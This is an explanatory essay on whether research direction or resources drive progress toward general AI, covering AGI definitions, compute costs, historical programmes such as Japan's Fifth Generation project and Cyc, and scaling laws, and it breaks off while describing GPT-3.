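# Whether Research Focus or Resources Determine Progress Toward General AI

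## What is being compared

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Its opposite is a system that does a single task, such as reading X-rays or playing chess. People tend to explain how fast the field is approaching general AI, and who is ahead, in one of two ways. Some credit research focus, meaning that somebody picked the right problem and stuck to it. Others think resources decide the outcome, so whoever pays for the most computer chips, data and researchers gets there first.

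The main words in that dispute each have more than one meaning, so people who seem to disagree about the facts are sometimes using the words differently.

### General AI and the trouble with measuring it

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition instead required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, recounts this history and concludes that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress.

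*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts the competing definitions of general AI now in use. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Expert surveys often ask about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Some forecasters look for a measurable impact on the whole economy rather than for particular abilities. The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this defect in the definitions as worse than immaturity, because more evidence about the system will not resolve it.

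The problem became practical in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisers add that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

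Scoring rules matter as much as tests. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten domains and averages the results into a single score, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. This lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this and proposes scores that reduce the effect. For a system with 90 points in one domain and 10 in another, the ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) is only 30. Raising the stronger score to 100 adds five points to the average but less than two to the geometric mean. A lab that spends heavily on what its models already do well will therefore seem to progress faster by the ordinary average than by the geometric mean. Any claim that money or insight "drove progress toward AGI"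 depends on a choice of scale, even if that choice is unstated.

### Focus, and two kinds of narrowness

A research direction is a problem and a family of methods for solving it, such as predicting text with neural networks. Focus can mean choosing the right direction or concentrating effort on a direction once chosen. A lab may assign its whole staff to a direction that fails, or it may pursue the right one as one of thirty small projects and give it too few resources. To find out whether the choice mattered, one would compare groups with similar resources that chose different directions, and for concentration, groups that chose the same direction but devoted different shares of their effort to it.

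"Narrow" is also ambiguous. A company's agenda may be narrow because it builds single-task products or because it relies on few methods. A firm that sold a hundred specialised systems, each with its own technique, would be narrow only in the first sense. The leading labs have done nearly the reverse, using a narrow choice of method to pursue a very broad product. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that modern AI may look like a diverse set of techniques for particular capabilities, but that most of them harness the intelligence from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

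So anyone who complains that an agenda is "too narrow for general AI" needs to specify whether they mean its methods or the system it aims to build. Some researchers think building a broadly capable system is the wrong aim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are not truly general, so a target modelled on humans cannot be general either, and recommends specialised systems that adapt. Someone could accept this argument and still think the field uses too few methods.

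### What resources consist of

Resources are money, computing hardware, data and staff. Money buys the other three, though not at the same speed. A company can raise a billion dollars well before it can build a data centre.

Compute is the amount of calculation used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Converting FLOP to dollars requires the chip's maximum speed, the fraction of that speed a job achieves, and the hourly rent. A common Nvidia chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At a quarter of that speed and two dollars an hour, a dollar buys roughly 4.5 × 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^24 operations costs a little over two million dollars.

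The leading labs work far above that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years before. Its estimates for four other labs range from 1.6 million at Google DeepMind down to about 600,000 at SpaceXAI, but the margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Only part of this compute goes to research. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and answering its users. Spending has kept climbing. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is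 increasing by 4x per year*.

Data and staff are harder to count. Labs now use compute to generate some of their data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented family of language models, used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate artificial training data.

### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The first stage of training is called pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Repeating this a great many times produces a base model.

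Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gave "really" 2%, "like" 25% and "chocolate" 5%, the negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00, and the loss is about 2.76. A better model that gave "chocolate" 20% instead would have a lower loss, about 2.30. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 16, meaning it was about as unsure as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, while the better model's is about ten. Loss falls in a regular pattern as models, data and compute grow, which is described by formulas known as scaling laws.

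The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training, the stage after pretraining, as moderately demanding in compute and very demanding in labour, whereas pretraining demands a lot of compute and data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on selected examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Training on correctness, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, produced much of the recent gain in reasoning. One set of chips generates attempts at a problem, and another updates the model on the results. For Olmo 3, generating the attempts took most of the time and energy.

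Finally, developers add a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

Loss covers only pretraining, so it can miss a great deal of progress. OpenAI published its own loss record in November 2026, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes how little difference it shows between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of that period, the score on the ten domains of cognitive tests in *A Definition of AGI* doubled, mostly because of post-training. Losses are also hard to compare between labs, which cut text into tokens differently, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

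### Training compute and experiment compute

Training compute is what goes into the run that produces a given model. Experiment compute is what a lab spends on trying out ideas, including the ones that fail, before and between such runs. Public discussion mostly concerns training compute, yet it is the smaller bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

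| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remainder includes compute for artificial data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs would make up a somewhat larger share of operations performed. MiniMax's higher figure depends on a rough guess about one video model. Still, the gap is large enough to remain after these corrections, and it also appears in much smaller projects. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the making of an artificial training corpus that took 16,044 chip-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final corpus and the rest into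 exploration.

Confusing training compute with total compute, which includes experiments, can reverse a conclusion about whether ideas replaced resources. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its total compute was probably higher, because OpenAI's research compute budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

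The two accounts also begin to overlap on experiment compute. A frontier lab, one with some of the most capable models, faces many plausible directions and spends compute to find out which of them work. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can in principle avoid much of this spending by reading papers, hearing rumours or training on the leader's outputs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with that explanation but Z.ai's is not, so the evidence from three companies settles little.

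### Three questions, and what multiplication does to them

Someone who asks whether focus or resources matter more may be asking any of these:

1. What explains the progress the whole field has made so far?
2. What decides which organisation is ahead?
3. What would one more dollar, or one more good idea, add now?

The answers can differ, as a toy model shows. Suppose progress is the quality of a lab's ideas times its compute, so that doubling either one doubles progress and without either there is none. If two labs start out equal and good ideas spread to both, but one buys more chips, the gap between them comes entirely from compute, even though each lab's progress still depends on ideas.

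| | Ideas | Compute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lab A now | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Lab B now | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Lab A's growth can be divided between ideas and compute, but its total of 32 points cannot, because it would have no points without ideas and none without compute. The points doubled five times, three times through ideas and twice through compute, so ideas explain most of the growth. They explain none of Lab A's lead over Lab B, which has the same ideas and half the chips.

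The value of the next dollar depends on prices, which the table leaves out. If a billion dollars would either double Lab B's compute or pay for researchers who improve its ideas by a quarter, buying chips would raise its score to 32, while hiring researchers would raise it only to 20. If no chips are for sale, hiring researchers is the better use of the money. An extra unit of compute now adds 8 points in either lab, compared with 1 at the start, because better ideas make each chip more productive.

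This model leaves out that real labs also use compute to find ideas. If the quality of ideas equals the square root of compute times a number *f*, which stands for how promising the chosen problem is, then doubling compute multiplies the product by about 2.8 instead of 2. The extra factor of 1.4 counts as better ideas, even though the lab got it by buying more compute. But *f* multiplies the whole product, so if a lab chooses a problem that leads nowhere, *f* is close to zero and no realistic budget can make up for it.

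## What the choice of problem decided in AI's history up to 2017

In the toy model, no realistic budget makes up for choosing a problem that leads nowhere. The decades before large language models provide a rough test of this claim, because governments and companies spent heavily on one research direction while a few small groups kept working on another.

The money went to symbolic AI, whose researchers wrote knowledge as facts and rules and built programs to draw conclusions from them. An expert system, for instance, held the rules a specialist uses in one field, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". Neural networks learn from examples instead of written rules. Sara Hooker writes in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that symbolic methods dominated from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Three large programmes began near the end of that period.

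### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), it cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over ten years and had a staff of around 100 young engineers. They came from Japanese electronics companies to work at a new central institute, ICOT. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing. To perform this inference, the engineers set out to build parallel computers, which run many processors at once.

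They started from Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and then asks questions. Given a rule defining grandmothers and the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, a Prolog system can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother. It tries one rule after another and backs up when one fails. This search was hard to combine with parallel machines. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how the project moved to a related family of languages, in which the machine commits to the first rule whose opening condition holds. These languages suited parallel processors better but lacked the automatic search for alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

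Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, later surveyed the results with a colleague in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993). The machines reached the planned speed of 150 million logical inferences a second, and Feigenbaum rated the programming system as excellent. But the applications never got past demonstrations, and the companies lost interest. Shapiro (1992), whose work had shaped the change of language, concluded that the institute had met its technical goals without proving that logic programming was better than the alternatives. He blamed the short time left for applications and, even more, the artificial setting, in which applications were built by people who had no need for them.

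Many foreign observers blamed the hardware. The institute built special machines for logic just as ordinary microprocessors were getting faster every year. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) acknowledges the criticism that the institute naively tried to leapfrog those microprocessors. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, date a clear shift towards general-purpose hardware from 1985 and say the institute was not flexible enough to follow. It also did too little to move its software onto existing commercial machines.

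The project has a reputation for failure partly because people judge it by a goal it did not have. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) write in *Japan's technology policy* that the ministry wanted basic research, not greater industrial competitiveness. The project did fairly well by that standard, and Tick, who had worked at the institute, thought its most overlooked success was training a generation of computer scientists.

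Poor hardware choices can explain why companies did not adopt the software, but they are a weaker explanation for why the project brought general AI no closer. Logic programs have since run far faster on ordinary computers than on anything ICOT built, without producing general intelligence. The research direction is the more likely cause of that part of the failure.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

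The US defence research agency, DARPA, spent $1,000,417,775.68 on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, according to accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained for *Strategic Computing* (2002). The planners wanted machines that could run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. To get them, DARPA tried to advance chips, parallel computers and AI software together. Universities and companies did the work, and in 1990 the speech programme alone had fourteen projects at eleven institutions. Three applications were meant to drive the technology's development: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy.

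DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems and computer vision were the biggest disappointments. Researchers had built software for various kinds of reasoning, including reasoning under uncertainty, but could not combine it into one general-purpose system. Expert systems did work in narrower uses. The navy adopted two, and in 1990 planners used another, DART, to organise the movement of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

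Management was poor throughout. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to build up basic technology and see what it made possible, while DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted fixed applications on a timetable. Both had left by the end of 1985. Budget cuts followed, and later managers changed the priorities again. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected.

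However, speech recognition went through the same turnover at the same agency and met or exceeded its 1983 goals. By autumn 1989, Sphinx could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, in close to real time. Whereas the expert systems depended on people writing rules, Sphinx learned statistical models of speech sounds from recordings. It could also use the probability of one word following another, an early relative of the prediction that language models now perform. Because the institutions were similar and the directions differed, this is close to an ideal comparison, and it suggests that direction mattered a good deal.

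The comparison is imperfect, though, because speech recognition had a narrower target. Its manager from 1988, Charles Wayne, also made the competing teams test their systems on standard samples, so management could account for some of the difference. For the land vehicle, the effects of method and hardware are also hard to separate, because vision needed far more computation than speech did.

### Cyc

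Cyc is the best case for blaming the research direction, since it kept the same leader and basic plan for four decades. Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in 1984 to start it. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stalled, which convinced him that a machine needs a large stock of common sense before it can learn by itself. The plan was for his staff to write down things people never bother to say, such as that an apple falls when you let go of it, until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

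Several dozen researchers first worked on Cyc inside MCC, a consortium of American companies. Lenat's article *CYC* describes the project after about 100 person-years of work, when staff had entered around a million common-sense axioms by hand. The project became an independent company, Cycorp, in 1994 and won its first substantial government contract in 1996, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. By 2016, Lenat was licensing the system through another company and attributed the timing partly to the system's "doneness", according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*.

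The learning stage never came. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Although its budget averaged only about $5 million a year, the project eventually used the doubled estimate of labour and produced about sixty times the doubled estimate of rules. If the plan had been sound, some sign of the promised transition to learning should have appeared along the way.

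Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity, which left outsiders with no evidence of general intelligence to examine. More openness might have exposed the problem sooner or led to better uses for the knowledge base, but it probably would not have turned hand-written rules into a system that learns from reading. Cyc is a natural example of the argument in Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

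### One bet made several times

These three programmes had common origins, so they were not separate tests of symbolic AI. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that Japan's planners based their project loosely on Feigenbaum's expert systems and consulted him. He praised the plan in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American computer science departments warning of the Japanese threat. In their 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck called for an American programme of similar scale.

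DARPA's initiative and MCC, where Lenat built Cyc, followed Japan's Fifth Generation project. Europe responded with the $1.5 billion ESPRIT programme and Britain with the $500 million Alvey programme. Garvey points out that the Japanese project, the supposed threat, did not include a plan for commercial products.

So governments chose symbolic AI by watching one another, and a few persuasive people influenced several of them, rather than each government assessing the evidence independently. Because their mistakes were closely related, the record is weaker evidence that large programmes choose badly. Adding up the budgets also overstates how much exploration the money bought. The world would have learned more from three billion dollars spread over ten directions than from the same sum spent mostly on one.

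### Neural networks in the lean years

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio spent much of the same period on neural networks, which many AI researchers considered a dead end. Their central tool was backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each adjustable number in a network contributes to its error.

Suppose a network has just two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the input is 1, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is 0.5. Calculus, applied backwards from the output, gives the slope of the error as 2 for *b* and 3 for *a*. The error therefore rises when either number rises, and faster for *a*, so training lowers both numbers slightly and lowers *a* more. The same method works through many layers, and the computation required grows only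 in proportion to the size of the network.

Hooker traces backpropagation to 1963, with rediscoveries in 1976 and the 1980s. In 1989 LeCun combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. By then, most parts of modern image recognition existed, more than twenty years before the field as a whole accepted them.

The three researchers had small groups at established institutions. LeCun was at Bell Labs, owned by the telephone company AT&T, and by the late 1990s his team's system was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Hinton worked at the University of Toronto and Bengio at the University of Montreal. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme under Hinton that brought the three together. Their support was modest but lasting, and they could continue their work without promising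 a thinking machine within ten years.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that neural networks lost this lottery for decades.

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but each of the million entries in the result can be calculated independently, so hundreds of processors could share the work. The standard processor of the time, the CPU, handled long sequences of varied instructions well, but it did few things at once and had to move all its data through a narrow channel to memory. It was too slow for training deep networks, which have many layers.

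Several teams built special chips. Hooker mentions HipNet-1 and an analogue neural-network chip from 1991, which were promising but short-lived because each revision required expensive custom manufacturing and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so special designs had to keep ahead of them. Competition from ordinary processors also hurt the Fifth Generation machines.

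The solution was hardware developed for video games. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, perform the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which both drawing a scene and multiplying matrices require. Millions of players paid for the cost of developing GPUs, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

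The argument has weak points. Suitable machines existed earlier, at least for some experiments. In 1987, two researchers ran backpropagation on a Connection Machine, a massively parallel computer that DARPA had funded. Neural networks also lacked large labelled datasets, which faster chips alone would not have supplied. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software for upcoming designs, which creates a market for them. Hooker concedes that it is hard to show what would have happened to an idea on different hardware.

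More importantly, symbolic AI lost even though it had suitable software and hardware. Lisp and Prolog, the standard AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules, and governments and companies built machines to run them. Faster computers later benefited symbolic programs as well as neural networks. Hardware can explain why neural networks took off late, but not why symbolic AI didn't also take off when computing became cheap.

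### AlexNet

The 2012 ImageNet competition persuaded most of the field. Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a system later known as AlexNet. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the systems then had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used older methods.

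Krizhevsky trained the network on two consumer graphics cards in five to six days. In that time the cards could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 operations, which now cost less than four dollars at the rental price worked out earlier. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but even a single network had an error of about 18%.

AlexNet was similar in design to LeCun's 1998 cheque-reading network. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 60,000 in LeCun's network, and some improvements such as simpler arithmetic inside each unit. AlexNet is a good example of research direction mattering more than resources, since any large technology company could have bought the two graphics cards used to train it. Hinton's team had the necessary experience because he had kept working on neural networks.

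Yet the competition was possible only because Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had recruited tens of thousands of online workers to label millions of images, and the graphics cards came from an industry that had spent years and billions of dollars on graphics. The Toronto group did not have to fund either effort. A small group with the right problem could use large resources that other people had built for other reasons.

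### The Transformer

Five years later, the next important design came from a large company. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, nearly all at Google, introduced the Transformer to improve machine translation. The leading translation systems read a sentence one token at a time, and each step depended on the one before, which left much of a GPU idle.

The Transformer handles all the tokens of a passage at once during training, using an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. With two tokens whose scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first token contributes most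 of the result. For a whole passage the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that produces the weights. Nearly all of it is matrix multiplication. The design won partly because its inventors fitted it to the hardware they had.

The larger Transformer model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard score for translation. By the paper's estimate, training took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. That much computation would cost about fifty dollars today.

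That number covers only a final training run, so it doesn't show that the Transformer was another success for a small group with few resources. The team also tried many variations, and Google provided salaries, software, translation data and colleagues. Bengio's group in Montreal had published an earlier form of attention for translation in 2014, so part of the idea came from a university. How much Google's resources contributed is uncertain. Eight people elsewhere could have trained the model on one such machine, but fewer places would have had those eight people working on that problem.

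Because the Transformer succeeded, chipmakers now design hardware for the operations it uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this may hold back other methods, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps.

### Direction and resources together

The table sorts the cases by their resources and by whether their research direction was fruitful. A direction counts as fruitful if today's most capable general systems use methods derived from it.

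| | Direction later fruitful | Direction not fruitful so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Large resources** | Speech recognition in Strategic Computing; the Transformer | Fifth Generation project; expert systems in Strategic Computing; Cyc |
| **Small resources** | Hinton, LeCun and Bengio in the lean years; AlexNet; neural-network chips around 1990 | Teknowledge and IntelliCorp; capsule networks |

Some of these placements are debatable. Counting only its training run would move the Transformer down a row, and Cyc's annual budget was small by DARPA's standards. But the right-hand column has no case where money made up for a poor direction, which fits the toy model. A good direction was not enough for the chip builders in the left-hand column, whose projects failed even though they were right about neural networks and parallel hardware.

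Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were start-ups that grew out of university research on expert systems. DARPA paid both to develop general tools for building such systems, but Roland and Shiman report that this support did not save the companies, which went back to their earlier niches. Many other small groups have announced plans for general AI and produced little that anyone now uses.

Capsule networks are a more troubling case because Hinton was one of their inventors. He and two colleagues published a well-known version in 2017, the same year as the Transformer. It was meant to help a network recognise an object from different angles and understand how its parts fit together. Hooker reports that capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and similar chips. They may have been a poor idea or only a poor match for the hardware, and nobody has tried them at a scale that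 would settle it. Either way, Hinton's good judgement about neural networks did not guarantee that his next idea would succeed.

What goes in each column also depends on when one fills it in. In 1985 a sensible observer would have put expert systems on the left, since companies were buying them, and neural networks on the right. A funder choosing between the two had none of the evidence that now makes the choice look obvious. Neural networks also became more promising as chips and data improved, so *f*, the toy model's number for how promising a problem is, depended partly on resources.

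Survivorship bias distorts the record further. Suppose 200 small groups each have a 2% chance of a breakthrough, and five large programmes each have a 40% chance. On average, the small groups produce four breakthroughs and the large programmes two. Anyone who studies only the breakthroughs will find twice as many from small groups, even though each large programme was twenty times as likely to succeed. The real chances can't be calculated, because nobody has a full list of the small groups that worked on AI between 1982 and 2017.

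Large failures are easier to find than small ones because they leave contracts and former managers behind, but people gradually forget them too. DARPA closed Strategic Computing without a public review, and Roland and Shiman note that DARPA's directors never mention the programme when they list the agency's successes for Congress.

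## How computing power turns into capability

Neural networks had to wait until graphics cards made them practical to train. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, presents such delays as normal in AI research. His main conclusion from seventy years of the field is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

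### Sutton's four cases

Most computer chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Those researchers complained that people didn't play this way. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and that work became irrelevant once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. Programs learn from these games to estimate which side is winning in any position.

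In the 1970s, DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. These statistical methods needed far more computation, and they won. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes that researchers had specified. Modern networks learn what to look for, with little built in by people beyond convolution.

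Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve. If that were true, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to get better results, and it does help immediately and is satisfying to do. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods built on human knowledge are usually too complicated to take advantage of it.

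The essay cites selected cases where the general method won, and it doesn't quantify how much extra computation helps. Scaling-law researchers have since measured this for language models.

### A scaling law, step by step

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

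L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the extra loss from too small a network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

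Size and data both cost compute. To make a prediction, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is about six:

C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. At the rental price used earlier, the same amount of computation would cost about $700,000 today.

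With a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the size of its model must halve the amount of text. The best split is the point where shifting a little compute from size to data gains exactly as much as it loses. Calculus puts it where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The effect of a bigger budget follows in a few steps:

1. Since N^α and D^β must grow in proportion, and N times D must grow with C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.45. The best D grows as about C^0.55.
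2. Substituting these back, both terms of the reducible loss shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.154.
3. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, which is about 0.70. The model becomes 2.8 times larger and trains on 3.5 times as much text.
4. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 90 times as much.

The published fit contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fit them poorly. Rounding the exponents had introduced a bias, and the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The refitted formula has E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366. Under this fit, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.66, and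 halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. The table applies both fits to larger compute budgets, always at the best split.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Reducible loss, published fit | Reducible loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.2 million | 0.221 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 | $22 million | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | $220 million | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| 10^27 | $2.2 billion | 0.077 | 0.042 |

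This is the strongest version of the argument for resources. A lab that knows the curve can lower its loss for a roughly predictable cost, without a new idea. But each further reduction costs much more. In the published fit, the first tenfold increase in computing power in the table lowers the loss by 0.066, while the third costs a hundred times as much and lowers it by only 0.032.

The lower rows also extend the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, in which the largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The general shape of the curve is much better established than any particular exponent. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that different training set-ups and curve-fitting methods can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which had smaller prediction errors in most of the paper's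 tests.

### What a better formula was worth

Even in this account, labs that bought more compute still needed research. In an earlier scaling law, published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Labs followed this advice, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan's team had used mostly very small models and had given every run the same training schedule, which made training on less data look worse than it was. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

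DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so its balance of parameters to training tokens may not explain the whole gain. But by the corrected formula, a model with a good balance would have needed only about half of Gopher's compute to reach the same loss.

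Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is still a common rule of thumb, but it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers train smaller models on much more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had tested the effect of scale two years before Chinchilla. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It could attempt tasks it hadn't been trained for, but usually did them badly. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, suspected that this ability would grow with size. They kept GPT-2's basic method, expanded the training text to 570 gigabytes from more varied sources, and trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3.

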